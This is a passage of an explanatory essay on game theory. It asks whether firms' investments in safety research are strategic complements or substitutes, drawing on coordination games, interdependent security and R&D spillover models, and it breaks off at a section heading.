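# Strategic complementarity and multiple equilibria in firms' investment in safety research

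## Why the same incentives can leave firms at low or high safety research

Two firms' investments are strategic complements when more investment by one raises the other's return to investing more, and strategic substitutes when it lowers that return. When investments are complements, a group of firms can settle at more than one level of investment under the same costs and rewards. For safety research, this implies that an industry in which every firm invests little might have been one in which every firm invests a great deal, even with the same technology, customers and laws.

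Safety research is work mainly intended to reduce the harm that a firm's products or operations may cause. Examples include a carmaker's crash studies and an AI developer's research on whether its model deceives users. Safety research can be hard to separate from work on product quality or security, since making cars safer also helps sell them. It must therefore be clear what any spending figure includes.

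Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competitive pressure could lead AI companies to underinvest in safety, and that fixing this may require solving collective action problems between them. But a remedy for one kind of collective action problem can fail completely for another. An example with two firms and two levels of spending is enough to show why.

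### Two firms, two levels of spending

Firms A and B each choose High or Low safety research without knowing the other's choice. Each cell below shows A's profit, then B's, after research costs and in arbitrary units.

| | B chooses High | B chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses High** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **A chooses Low** | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

Profits like these could arise if customers will pay for safety only once they have two tested products to compare. A firm that invests alone then bears the cost and earns nothing for it, while its rival benefits slightly from its findings.

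A firm's best response is the investment that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others invest. If B chooses High, A gets 6 from High and 4 from Low, so A's best response is High. If B chooses Low, A gets 0 from High and 3 from Low, so A's best response is Low. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for B.

An equilibrium is a set of investments in which each firm's is a best response to the others'. Both-High is an equilibrium, because a firm that dropped to Low would fall from 6 to 4. Both-Low is one as well, because a firm that moved to High by itself would fall from 3 to 0. When one firm is High and the other Low, each would do better by switching, so neither mixed cell is an equilibrium. (There is a further equilibrium in which both firms choose at random, but a small change in either firm's odds upsets it.)

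Both firms earn twice as much at both-High as at both-Low. If they are at both-Low, they are in a coordination failure, an equilibrium that every firm would give up for another available one but that none can leave alone. Each firm stays at Low because it expects the other to do the same. High is also the riskier choice, since a firm that picks it loses 3 if its rival stays Low and gains only 2 if its rival is High too. Game theorists study this kind of risk as risk dominance, and it bears on which equilibrium firms reach.

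Low spending alone is therefore weak evidence about whether firms could benefit from safety research. In this table, they benefit considerably if both do it.

### Changing one number

Now suppose a firm that stays Low while its rival goes High earns 7 instead of 4, perhaps because it can copy most of the rival's results and use the money it saved to take the rival's customers.

| | B chooses High | B chooses Low |
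|---|---|---|
| **A chooses High** | 6, 6 | 0, 7 |
| **A chooses Low** | 7, 0 | 3, 3 |

Against a Low rival, Low still yields 3 and High yields 0, but against a High rival, Low now yields 7 and High yields 6. Low is therefore the best response whatever the other firm does, so the only equilibrium is for both firms to choose Low. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The firms would still prefer 6 each to 3 each, but confidence in one another is no longer enough to make them both choose High, because even a firm that is certain its rival will choose High does better by choosing Low.

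Under the definition above, both-Low in this second table is not a coordination failure, because the outcome the firms would prefer is not an equilibrium. Someone who describes an industry as stuck at a low level of safety research may have either table in mind. Observing the industry does not settle which one applies, because in both cases the two firms are at Low and earn 3 each. The tables differ in what a Low firm would earn against a High rival, which cannot be observed while every firm is at Low.

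*Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) traces this distinction to two games that the economist Amartya Sen described in 1967 when discussing how much a society should save. Sen's "isolation paradox" is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In his "assurance problem", cooperating is a player's best response if and only if all the others cooperate. With two firms, this is the game in the first table. With ten, the condition is very demanding, because a single firm choosing Low would make Low the best response for the other nine. Most industries are probably closer to a milder version, in which High is a firm's best response once enough others have chosen it.

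In *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, Snidal (1985) argued that scholars of international institutions tended to treat the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation, even though coordination problems have very different properties. An overview from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute similarly distinguishes competitive races in AI from coordination problems, such as building common platforms, in which individual and collective interests mostly align.

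### Why the two cases need different remedies

Suppose the two firms agree to go High, but nobody can enforce the agreement. In the first table the agreement is self-enforcing, because a firm that expects its rival to keep it earns 6 by keeping it too and 4 by breaking it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each firm gains 1 by breaking the agreement and knows that its rival does too.

The two tables differ even more when one firm makes a commitment. If A visibly and irrevocably binds itself to High, B follows in the first table and both earn 6. In the second, B stays Low and earns 7, while A earns 0. The advice that a responsible firm should lead by example is therefore sound in the first case but harmful to the leader in the second.

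A penalty can work in both, but its size and duration matter. Let a regulator charge a firm an amount *F* whenever it chooses Low. In the prisoner's dilemma, High becomes the better choice against a High rival once *F* exceeds 1, and against a Low rival once *F* exceeds 3. That gives three ranges:

- If *F* is below 1, both-Low remains the only equilibrium.
- If *F* is between 1 and 3, both-High becomes an equilibrium, but both-Low survives alongside it.
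- If *F* is above 3, only both-High remains.

A penalty in the middle range turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. Both firms can now sustain High, but only if each expects the other to choose it. In the first table, too, a penalty above 3 rules out both-Low. There the regulator could withdraw the penalty once both firms had moved to High, because neither would gain by switching back, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma they would return to Low as soon as the penalty ended. Any such penalty also requires someone to observe how much a firm spends on safety research, which is hard when people disagree about what counts as safety research.

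Hammond discusses a gentler way to make the same conversion, in which each player who follows a rule strengthens it and so increases the reward for following it. He points out that in a large population one player barely changes the share who conform, so defecting may well remain the better choice. A shared reputation for safety would presumably have this weakness in an industry of hundreds of firms, but much less so in one of four or five.

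### Where the terms come from

The strategic sense of "complements" and "substitutes" comes from the study of markets with few sellers. In *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a working paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 1985, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1983) asked how a firm's action in one market changes its rivals' behaviour in a second. The answer depended on whether more aggressive play by one firm (a lower price or a higher quantity) raises or lowers its rivals' marginal profitability, the extra profit they would make by being slightly more aggressive themselves.

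Competition in prices can make firms' choices either strategic complements or strategic substitutes, and so can competition in quantities, depending on the shape of demand. Likewise, knowing that firms compete hard or sell similar products is not enough to tell whether one firm's safety research raises or lowers the return to another's.

In the first table, a firm's gain from choosing High over Low is −3 against a Low rival (0 less 3) and +2 against a High rival (6 less 4). The investments are complements because this gain rises when the rival chooses High. The gain also rises in the prisoner's dilemma, from −3 to −1, so the investments are complements there too, but only the first table has two equilibria.

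Both firms choosing Low is an equilibrium if neither would gain by switching to High alone, and both choosing High is an equilibrium if neither would gain by switching to Low alone. If each firm strictly prefers one level of research for each choice its rival could make, both outcomes can be equilibria only when the gain from choosing High over Low is negative against a Low rival and positive against a High one. The gain must therefore rise when the rival moves from Low to High, which is strategic complementarity. Complementarity is not sufficient, however, because if the gain rises but stays negative, both firms still choose Low.

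### Cooper and John's result

Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, established the general version for choices that vary continuously. They were studying unemployment. Economists had already built several quite different-looking models in which an economy gets stuck at low output. In one, people produce only if they expect to find trading partners, and in another, everyone's output depends on whoever contributes least. Cooper and John put the common structure into a single game and distinguished two features that are easy to confuse.

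A player's action can change the others' payoffs, which is called a spillover, and it can change their best choices, which is called complementarity or substitutability. A firm may profit a good deal from its rival's safety research and still have no reason to do more of its own, like the firm earning 7 in the prisoner's dilemma. From here on, "spillover" has the narrower meaning used in the economics of research, which is the part of one firm's research result that benefits others without payment.

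In their game all players are alike. Write *V*(*x*, *e*) for the payoff of a firm that invests *x* while every other firm invests *e*. The firm raises *x* until a further unit adds nothing to its payoff, and the resulting best response changes with *e* at the rate

ρ = −*V*₁₂ / *V*₁₁.

Here *V*₁₁ measures how quickly the return to the firm's own investment diminishes, and it is negative by assumption. *V*₁₂ measures how the others' investment changes that return. The slope ρ therefore has the same sign as *V*₁₂, which is positive for complements and negative for substitutes.

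In a symmetric equilibrium, all firms invest the same amount *e*, and each firm's best response to the others investing *e* is to invest *e* too. On a graph, this is where the best-response curve crosses the 45-degree line. A flat or falling curve can cross that line only once, so multiple symmetric equilibria require the curve to rise over some range of investment, which means that firms' investments are strategic complements in that range.

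Cooper and John state that strategic complementarity is not sufficient for multiple equilibria. For example, if each firm's best response is to invest 2 plus half of what the others invest, the investments are complements, but the only equilibrium is 4. Multiple equilibria require the best-response curve to have a slope of at least 1 somewhere, so that a firm matches the others' increases at least one for one. Even that does not guarantee a second equilibrium, but a slope above 1 at an equilibrium does. In their game, the curve starts above the 45-degree line (where a firm's investment equals the others') and ends below it, so if it crosses the line from below at some point, it must also cross on either side of that point.

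Weaker complementarity still amplifies changes in investment, an effect Cooper and John call a multiplier. In the example just given, if a change in the law raises every firm's best response by 1, to 3 plus half of what the others invest, the equilibrium rises from 4 to 6. This is twice the initial increase because each firm also responds to the others' increases. A large jump in an industry's spending therefore does not prove that it has moved from one equilibrium to another.

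When there are several equilibria and a firm always benefits from more investment by others, all the firms prefer the equilibrium with the highest investment. Even there, they invest less than they would if they chose jointly, because no firm takes into account how its investment benefits the others. This ranking is based only on the firms' own payoffs and excludes the people their products might harm.

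The result also applies only to symmetric equilibria, in which all firms choose the same level. If a firm that goes High alone in the prisoner's dilemma table earns 4 instead of 0, the gain from choosing High is +1 against a Low rival and −1 against a High one, so the investments are substitutes. There are then two equilibria, each with one firm at High and the other at Low. Identical firms with the same incentives can therefore end up at different levels without complementarity, but all-Low and all-High cannot both be equilibria without it.

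### The order of work

The claim that an industry is stuck at low safety research requires, first, that firms' investments be complements over at least some range. Otherwise there is no higher symmetric equilibrium for the industry to reach. Complements can still produce only one equilibrium, so the next step is to find the equilibria and check which ones survive small disturbances. If more than one does, the model has to explain which one firms reach and what would move them to another. It then has to include research cooperation, because firms that share results or costs face different payoffs from firms that invest separately. Finally, the claim has to be tested against data, including what AI developers have disclosed about their spending. The main difficulty there is distinguishing firms that respond to one another from firms that all respond to the same event.

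## Deciding whether one firm's safety research raises or lowers another's return

Two firms' safety research efforts are complements if *V*₁₂, the term in Cooper and John's formula for the slope of the best response, is positive, and substitutes if it is negative. The term is a cross-derivative of profit. If *V*(*x*, *y*) is the profit of a firm that does *x* units of safety research while its rival does *y*, then

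*V*₁₂ = ∂²*V* / ∂*x*∂*y*.

If the cross-partial derivative of a firm's payoff with respect to its own and its rival's safety research is zero, the firm can ignore its rival when deciding how much research to do. When firms choose only between High and Low, the equivalent measure is the firm's gain from choosing High over Low when its rival chooses High, minus that gain when its rival chooses Low.

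The profit in the formula has to include all the effects of the research. If safer products change prices or sales, the modeller solves for those first and then differentiates. The sign can also change with the amount of research, so evidence about firms that spend little may not hold for firms that spend a lot.

Several of the channels below fit one expression. Suppose a firm gains *G*(*z*) from a safety level *z*, and both firms' research contributes to it, so that *z* = *f*(*x*, *y*). Then

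*V*₁₂ = *G*″(*z*) *f*₁ *f*₂ + *G*′(*z*) *f*₁₂,

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the contributions of one more unit of own and rival research. The first term is negative when returns diminish, because the rival's work has already achieved part of what the firm's own work would have achieved. The second is positive when the rival's research makes the firm's own research more productive.

### Knowledge that firms copy and knowledge they have to learn to use

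If a battery maker publishes a list of materials that catch fire, its rivals can avoid those materials without doing any research, and they have fewer dangerous ones left to find. The usual way to model this is *z* = *x* + β*y*, where the spillover β is a share between 0 and 1. Here *f*₁₂ is zero, so *V*₁₂ = β*G*″(*z*), and the investments are substitutes whenever returns diminish.

Other findings are useful only to firms that do similar work themselves. A published method for detecting whether an AI model deceives its users is worth little to a developer with nobody able to run it. Cohen and Levinthal gave this ability to use outside knowledge the name "absorptive capacity" in 1989. Von Graevenitz (2004), in *Spillovers Reconsidered*, writes their model as

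*z* = *x* + β η(*x*, ν) *y*,

where η is the fraction of the available knowledge that the firm can absorb and ν is the difficulty of learning it. Since η rises with the firm's own research, *f*₁₂ is positive. Own research also matters more for learning when outside knowledge is harder to absorb.

Even with absorptive capacity, the firms' investments can be complements at some levels of knowledge and substitutes at others. In a simple version, *z* = *x* + β*xy* and *G*(*z*) = 10*z* − *z*²/2, so further knowledge is worth nothing once *z* reaches 10. The cross-derivative is then β(10 − 2*z*). The firms' research efforts are complements while *z* is below 5, because the effect of absorptive capacity is stronger than diminishing returns, and substitutes above 5, where diminishing returns outweigh it.

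The sign also depends on whether the firms' products are complements or substitutes. Von Graevenitz studied cost-reducing research under a broad class of spillovers in which own and rival research reinforce each other. The class includes Cohen and Levinthal's model and a simpler case, *z* = *xy*^β, in which the two firms' results are worth more together although neither firm has to learn anything. He showed that the investments are complements throughout if the products are complementary, like printers and ink. If the products are substitutes, the sign is indeterminate. The rival's research still makes the firm's own research more productive, but two effects work against this. A rival with lower costs takes sales from the firm, so a reduction in the firm's unit cost saves money on fewer units. A rival that does more research also absorbs more of the firm's results and uses them to compete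 more strongly.

So absorptive capacity favours complements without guaranteeing them. Cohen and Levinthal's data supported the idea that larger spillovers can encourage research, but that concerns how the return to *x* changes with β, whereas strategic complementarity concerns how it changes with *y*. The two effects can have opposite signs. In a variant by Grünfeld that von Graevenitz discusses, the absorbed fraction is (β + *sx*)/(1 + *sx*), with *s* a positive constant. For any β below 1, more rival research makes the firm's own research more useful, while a higher β makes it less useful, because knowledge that flows freely requires less preparation to absorb.

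Other studies come closer to measuring how one firm's research changes the return on another's. Griffith and colleagues found that an industry's own research helps it absorb knowledge from the technological frontier. They base this on an interaction between the industry's research and research at the frontier, which is the kind of term a test for complementarity needs. Von Graevenitz points out that such a term cannot show whether learning is the reason, since it would also appear if the results were simply worth more together. He also cites Maurseth, who found that patents tend to be more valuable when they are cited by patents in other technology fields, and less valuable when they are cited by newer patents in their own class. This suggests that one firm's findings can add to another's when the firms work on different parts of a problem and displace them when they work on the same part.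 The evidence shows that one firm's research can raise or lower the return on another's, but all of it concerns ordinary industrial research and it gives no estimate for safety research.

### Accidents that spread from one firm to another

Firms can also affect each other's incentives without exchanging knowledge. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, modelled airlines that decide whether to screen their passengers' baggage. On any trip, an airline that does not screen has probability *p* of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane, and probability *q* of accepting a bomb that destroys the other airline's plane after a transfer. Screening costs *c* and removes the risk from the bags an airline checks in itself. Airlines do not screen transferred bags, however, so an airline that screens is still at risk if its rival does not. A destroyed plane costs *L*, and an airline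 can lose it only once.

An airline's expected cost is then as follows.

| | Rival screens | Rival does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline screens** | *c* | *c* + *qL* |
| **Airline does not screen** | *pL* | *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* |

The last cell includes the factor (1 − *p*) because a transferred bomb adds to the loss only if a bomb in the airline's own baggage has not already destroyed the plane.

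If the rival screens, screening saves the airline *pL* − *c*. If the rival does not, the saving is *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* − *c* − *qL*, which simplifies to *p*(1 − *q*)*L* − *c*. The saving is larger by *pqL* when the rival screens, so the investments are complements. Both outcomes are equilibria when the first saving is positive and the second negative, which means

*p*(1 − *q*)*L* < *c* < *pL*.

Let *L* = 1000, *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.2 and *c* = 90. The range then runs from 80 to 100 and includes *c*. If its rival screens, an airline loses 90 by screening and expects to lose 100 by not screening, so it screens. If its rival does not screen, the airline expects to lose 290 with screening and 280 without, so it does not screen. When neither screens, each expects to lose 280, compared with 90 if both screened, but neither can reduce its expected loss by screening alone.

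The complementarity arises entirely because the loss can happen only once. Screening protects a plane that a transferred bomb may destroy anyway, so it is worth less when the rival does not screen. If two bombs did twice the damage of one, an airline would expect to lose 300 when neither it nor its rival screened. Screening would then save it 10 whether or not the rival screened. The rival's failure to screen would still add 200 to the airline's expected loss, but it would not affect the airline's decision.

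With two firms, the range of costs that allows both equilibria is a fraction *q* of *pL*. If the probability of contagion is one in a thousand, the cost of protection must be within a tenth of a percent of *pL* for both to exist, which would be a coincidence. With more firms, the range depends on how many of them a single accident can damage. A bomb destroys only one plane, and if a transferred bag is equally likely to go to any other airline, the lower limit with ten airlines is about 82 instead of 80. A computer virus can damage every machine on a network, and for *n* machines Kunreuther and Heal derive a lower limit of *p*(1 − *q*)^(*n*−1)*L*. In their computer example *q* cannot exceed *p*. Setting both to 0.1 gives a range of 90 to 100 for two machines and about 39 to 100 for ten. The lower limit falls towards zero as the number of machines grows, so multiple equilibria are possible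 over a much wider range of costs when one failure can damage the whole industry.

The sign also depends on what the protection covers. Suppose screening stopped bombs in bags transferred from the rival as well as those in bags checked in with the airline itself. With the numbers above, screening would save 190 if the rival did not screen and 10 if the rival did, so the investments would be substitutes. Kunreuther and Heal give vaccination as an example. If everyone else is vaccinated and the disease can come only from another person, the last person gains nothing from vaccination.

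Their model is about precautions, so it applies to research only where the research improves a firm's precautions. Research that stops a developer's own AI model from causing harm leaves the developer exposed to accidents at other firms, as baggage screening does. Research on defences that work against any developer's AI model is closer to vaccination. An industry's safety budget probably contains both kinds, so it could be misleading to say that the budget as a whole raises or lowers the return on other firms' research.

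### Attackers who choose the weakest target

The baggage model treats the probabilities as fixed, but attackers often look for the least protected target. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) notes that when one airline improves its security, attacks on the others become more likely. It gives visible burglar alarms as the clearest case of complementarity, since a house becomes a more likely target once its neighbours have alarms.

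A small example shows why this kind of complementarity needs separate treatment. One of three houses on a street is certain to be burgled, and the victim will lose 120. The burglar picks at random among the houses without alarms, or among all three if every house has one. An alarm reduces a household's expected loss by 40 if neither neighbour has one, by 60 if one neighbour does and by 80 if both do, so the alarms are complements. If an alarm costs 50, it is an equilibrium for no household to buy one and also an equilibrium for all three to buy one.

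But the households are better off if none of them has an alarm. Each then expects to lose 40. If they all install alarms, each pays 50 and still expects to lose 40, because the alarms only change which house is burgled. Cooper and John's ranking of equilibria does not apply, because each household is harmed when others invest more. Even if safeguards against misuse are found to be complements, a researcher would still have to check whether they reduce misuse overall or mainly divert it to another firm's product. If they mainly divert it, an industry with few safeguards is not in a coordination failure.

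### How separate efforts combine into one level of safety

Sometimes all firms depend on one common level of safety, such as the security of a shared network or the soundness of a shared component. Whether one firm's research raises or lowers another's return then depends on how their efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases in 1983, and Hal Varian later applied them to the reliability of computer systems. Let each firm gain *G*(*z*) from the common level *z*, with diminishing returns.

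In the weakest-link case, *z* is the smaller of *x* and *y*. Extra effort by a firm that already does more than its rival achieves nothing, but it becomes worthwhile once the rival catches up, so the efforts are complements. Kunreuther and Heal describe a similar case in computer networks, where a hacker who gets in through one unprotected machine can often compromise the rest.

When the efforts simply add up, *z* = *x* + *y* and *V*₁₂ = *G*″(*z*), which is negative, so the efforts are substitutes. This roughly describes two firms that search the same software for flaws, if each flaw is harder to find than the last.

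In the best-shot case, *z* is the larger of *x* and *y*. More effort by one firm can make the other's worthless, so these efforts are substitutes too. Heal and Kunreuther describe a similar case in research and development, where a firm may wait for another to solve a problem they share, unless being first brings an advantage such as a patent.

Suppose a large firm would choose 6 units of effort if it alone determined the common level, a small firm would choose 2, and each pays a constant cost per unit. If efforts add up, the firm with the most to gain sets the total, so the large firm supplies 6 and the small firm nothing. If the small firm did supply 2, the large firm would cut back to 4. In the weakest-link case, the firm with the least to gain limits the level. Neither firm supplies more than 2, because the large firm gains nothing by exceeding the small one. If something induced the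 small firm to supply 3, the large firm would match it.

Most real cases fall between these, and one formula covers them. Let *z* = (*x*^*r* + *y*^*r*)^(1/*r*), which approaches the weakest link as *r* becomes very negative, equals the sum at *r* = 1 and approaches the best shot as *r* becomes very large. If the gain is *G*(*z*) = *z*^*a*, with *a* between 0 and 1, then *V*₁₂ has the sign of *a* − *r*. The efforts are therefore complements only if *r* is less than *a*. The faster returns diminish (the lower *a* is), the closer the combination must be to the weakest link for this to hold.

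Firms' efforts to find a dangerous flaw may combine differently from their efforts to fix it. One laboratory's discovery of the flaw can serve the whole industry, which makes finding it a best-shot problem. Fixing it is a weakest-link problem if the industry is safe only once every firm has done so. Firms might therefore free-ride on one another's research even though their precautions are complements.

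### Competition in the product market

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) provides the standard model of research between competitors. Two firms first choose how much cost-reducing research to do, then how much to produce. The price is *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is their total output. A firm's unit cost is *k* − *x* − β*y*, where *k* is the cost without any research, *x* is the firm's own research, *y* is its rival's, and β is the fraction of the rival's research that spills over to it. The firm's research costs γ*x*²/2.

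Work backwards from the output decision. When both firms choose the output that maximises their own profit, each produces

(*a* − 2 × own unit cost + rival's unit cost) / 3*b*.

One more unit of research by the rival lowers the firm's unit cost by β and the rival's own unit cost by 1. The first effect raises the firm's output by 2β/3*b*, and the second reduces it by 1/3*b*. The firm's output therefore changes by (2β − 1)/3*b*. Substituting the unit costs into the output formula gives the firm's profit at the research stage:

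*V*(*x*, *y*) = [(*a* − *k*) + (2 − β)*x* + (2β − 1)*y*]² / 9*b* − γ*x*²/2.

Differentiating by *x* and then by *y* gives

*V*₁₂ = 2(2 − β)(2β − 1) / 9*b*.

Since the spillover β lies between 0 and 1, the cross-derivative has the same sign as 2β − 1. The research efforts are complements if β exceeds one half and substitutes if it is smaller. With *b* = 1, the cross-derivative is −0.24 at β = 0.2 and +0.16 at β = 0.8. The sign depends on β because a cost reduction is worth more to a firm that sells more units, and the rival's research increases the firm's sales only if enough of it spills over. The threshold is the same for any number of identical firms, because the calculation again produces the factor 2β − 1.

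This result differs from the earlier one, in which copied findings made for substitutes, because *G*″ has the opposite sign. In the battery example, each further finding was worth less than the last. Here profit rises with the square of output, so each cost reduction makes the next one more valuable, and returns (before the cost of research) increase. Whether easily copied research produces complements or substitutes thus depends on whether its returns increase or diminish.

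D'Aspremont and Jacquemin used the one-half threshold to compare research chosen separately with research chosen jointly. That differs from asking whether one firm's research raises or lowers the return to another's, but the threshold is the same in their model because the factor 2β − 1 also determines whether a firm gains or loses from its rival's research. A spillover above one half does not produce two equilibrium levels of investment in this model, since the best response is a straight line and the symmetric equilibrium is unique.

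The threshold falls when the products are less alike. Buccella, Fanti and Gori, in *The R&D investment decision game with product differentiation*, add a measure *d* of how substitutable the products are, which is 1 for identical products and 0 for unrelated ones. In their model, research efforts are complements when the spillover β exceeds *d*/2. A spillover of 0.3 therefore makes the efforts substitutes if the products are identical, but complements if *d* is 0.4. If the products are complementary, *d* is negative and the research efforts are always complements.

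β is hard to measure directly, but there are some clues to its size. In an erratum to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggested that generic research spills over more than applied development, and that results spread more easily when products are standardised. Standardisation is a less helpful clue than it looks, because standardised products also have a higher *d* and so need a larger spillover for complementarity.

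How much of this applies to safety research depends on how safety affects profit. If a carmaker pays compensation in proportion to the cars it sells, research that reduces the expected payment per car has the same effect as a reduction in unit cost. The algebra also holds if customers can see the improvement and will pay a fixed amount more per car for it, since a higher price and a lower unit cost affect profit in the same way in this model. It fails if the main danger is a single catastrophe whose cost does not grow with sales, because a larger firm has no greater reason to prevent it. The mechanism behind the threshold then disappears. If the harm falls on outsiders who cannot claim compensation, and customers do not care about it, the firm earns no return through this channel that a rival could raise or lower.

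The model also assumes that research always succeeds and that it requires money but no time. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin call their analysis "very partial". The figure of one half comes from assuming linear demand and competition in quantities, and there is no reason to expect the same number for safety research.

### Getting ahead and falling behind

Safety research takes time as well as money, and a firm that tests for longer may release its product after its rivals. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's argument about competitive pressure does not settle whether a firm loses less by being cautious when another firm is cautious too.

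Suppose that High research delays release, and that a firm earns *F* if it releases first, *T* if both firms release together and *Z* if it releases last. Against a High rival, choosing High means releasing together instead of first, which costs the firm *F* − *T*. Against a Low rival, it means releasing last instead of together, which costs *T* − *Z*. The investments are complements if *T* − *Z* is larger than *F* − *T*, meaning that, compared with releasing together, a firm loses more by releasing last than it gains by releasing first.

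Suppose a firm earns 10 if it releases first, 6 if both firms release together and 0 if it releases second. Delay reduces its payoff by 4 against a High rival and by 6 against a Low one, so the investments are complements, because the firm loses less by delaying when its rival is cautious. If firms that release together compete away most of their profit, the payoffs might instead be 10, 3 and 0. Delay then reduces the firm's payoff by 7 against a High rival and by 3 against a Low one, so the investments are substitutes, because delaying against a cautious rival gives up a valuable lead. Safety investments can therefore be complements or substitutes in a fierce race. If the two differences are equal, the rival's research has no effect on the return to the firm's own, even if being first is worth a great deal.

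The same condition applies when customers compare firms on safety. Choosing High research keeps a firm from falling behind a High rival and puts it ahead of a Low one. The investments are complements if customers punish the firm that is behind more than they reward the one that is ahead. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could give a seal of approval to airlines that screen all bags, since passengers would shun the others. That threat is presumably weak while few airlines have the seal, because passengers have few alternatives, and grows as more airlines join. If customers instead strongly favor the one firm with the best safety record and barely distinguish among the rest, a firm gains less from its own research once a rival has taken that position.

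### When one accident damages trust in everyone

An accident at one firm can turn customers or regulators against the whole industry, or it can send the firm's customers to its competitors. Let *s*(*x*) be the probability that a firm with research *x* avoids an accident. It earns *M* if neither firm has one, *R* if only its rival does and nothing if it has one itself. Before research costs, its expected profit is *s*(*x*)[*s*(*y*)*M* + (1 − *s*(*y*))*R*], so

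*V*₁₂ = *s*′(*x*) *s*′(*y*) (*M* − *R*).

More research makes an accident less likely, so both derivatives of *s* are positive and the sign is that of *M* − *R*. The investments are complements if a rival's accident reduces the firm's profit and substitutes if it increases that profit. In the second case, a firm gains most from being safe when its rival is likely to have an accident.

Suppose research raises the chance of avoiding an accident from 0.9 to 0.99 and *M* is 1000. If any accident destroys the market, then *R* is 0 and research is worth 81 against a Low rival and 89.1 against a High one. If the surviving firm takes over its rival's customers and *R* is 1500, research is worth 94.5 against a Low rival and about 90.5 against a High one. In both cases the rival's choice changes the value of research by a tenth or less, because an accident was already unlikely. Shared reputation can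 therefore give every firm a strong reason to want safe rivals but have little effect on how much research each firm chooses.

The sign of *M* − *R* is easier to observe than most quantities in this section. If other firms' sales or share prices fall after one firm has an accident, *R* is probably below *M*, and if they rise, *R* is probably above *M*.

### Adding the channels together

When several channels contribute separately to profit, their cross-derivatives add up. In the airline example, the rival's screening raised the return to screening by 20. If the firms could also copy each other's results, and a High rival's results made a firm's own research worth 30 less, the total would be −10 and the investments would be substitutes. When channels have opposite effects, a modeller therefore needs at least rough estimates of their sizes to determine the sign of the total. The clues below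 are a starting point, and most follow from the models rather than from tests on safety research.

| Channel | Sign | Observable clue |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that rivals can copy | Substitutes if returns diminish | Firms without research staff adopt published fixes, and firms drop projects after a rival publishes |
| Findings that take expertise to use | Towards complements, less surely if the products compete | Firms with their own safety teams adopt rivals' methods sooner and gain more from them |
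| Accidents that spread, where protection covers only a firm's own | Complements, often weakly unless one accident can reach many firms | Careful firms still suffer losses that began elsewhere |
| Accidents that spread, where protection covers every source | Substitutes | Protected firms escape harm whatever their rivals do |
| Attackers who seek the weakest target | Usually complements, though firms may prefer the low level | Attacks move to other firms after one improves its defences |
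| Common safety set by the weakest link | Complements | One careless firm undoes the work of the rest |
| Common safety set by the sum or the best effort | Substitutes | One large firm does most of the work, and others cut back when it does more |
| Lower expected harm per unit sold | Complements if the spillover exceeds *d*/2, in the linear model | A firm's sales rise after its rival's research succeeds |
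| Delay, or customers who compare firms | Complements if falling behind costs more than getting ahead earns | Late or less safe firms lose more than early or safer ones gain |
| Trust in the whole industry | Complements if a rival's accident lowers a firm's profit, substitutes if it raises it | Other firms' sales and share prices after an accident |

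## Finding the stable investment levels

If firms' investments are complements, general results limit where the firms can end up, even when the exact shape of the profit function is unknown. When each firm chooses a single amount of research, economists call the game supermodular if each firm's choices lie between a minimum and a maximum, its profit varies continuously, and more research by a rival never lowers the return to its own (*V*₁₂ is never negative). Returns do not have to diminish, and research may come in indivisible projects.

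### The lowest and highest equilibrium

A supermodular game always has a lowest and a highest equilibrium. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, credit this result to Donald Topkis, who published it in 1979. Vives (1990), in *Nash equilibrium with strategic complementarities*, extended it to a wider class of games and described how the equilibria between the two extremes are ordered.

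Suppose firms are identical, and let BR(*y*) be a firm's best response when every rival invests *y*. With complements, BR(*y*) never falls as *y* rises. If all firms start at zero, their best response is at least zero, their best response to that is at least as high, and so on. Investment therefore never falls from one round to the next, and because it cannot exceed the maximum, it settles at some level. That level is a best response to itself, so it is an equilibrium.

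Applying BR repeatedly, starting from zero investment, leads up to the lowest equilibrium. If all firms invest *e* in equilibrium, *e* is at least zero, so BR(*e*), which equals *e*, is at least BR(0). Repeating the argument shows that *e* is at least as high as every level reached this way. Starting from the maximum instead leads down to the highest equilibrium.

It also shows how the equilibria respond to better incentives. If a change in the law raises the return to safety research whatever rivals do, each step of the climb and the descent is at least as high as before, so the lowest and highest equilibria rise or stay the same. In an example from Milgrom and Roberts (1990), *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, traders look for partners, and a trader's search is worthwhile only if others search too. Making search more productive raises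 the highest equilibrium, but the lowest is still no search at all.

Milgrom and Roberts also showed that the lowest and highest equilibria limit how much firms invest outside equilibrium. Firms that rule out bad choices, and expect their rivals to do the same, will stay within these limits. Firms that learn from their rivals' recent choices will eventually do so too, under a wide range of learning rules.

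These limits can be too wide to be useful, since the minimum and maximum possible investments may themselves be equilibria. But they can also coincide, as in Milgrom and Roberts's model of an arms race. Each of two countries benefits from its lead over the other, with diminishing returns to a larger lead, and building arms becomes more expensive the faster a country does it. The countries' arms are complements, because a country that has fallen behind gains more from catching up. But when both have the same amount, neither leads, so an extra weapon is worth the same whatever that amount is. Since the marginal cost of a weapon rises with the amount built, it equals this value at only one level, which is the only equilibrium.

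When customers compare firms on safety, the firms' investments are complements if falling behind reduces a firm's profit by more than getting ahead raises it. This can support two equilibria when firms choose only between High and Low. But if firms can adjust their research by small amounts, the reward changes smoothly with the gap between them, and marginal costs rise, this competition supports only one common level of investment. The second equilibrium may therefore result from restricting the model to two levels.

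The results may still apply when *V*₁₂ is negative in places, because the modeller can check the logarithm of profit for complementarity instead. If profit is positive, taking its logarithm does not change which investment earns the most. Milgrom and Roberts do this with Jennifer Reinganum's 1981 model of firms racing to patent an invention. The model fails the test in its original form but passes after taking logarithms.

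### A model with three equilibria

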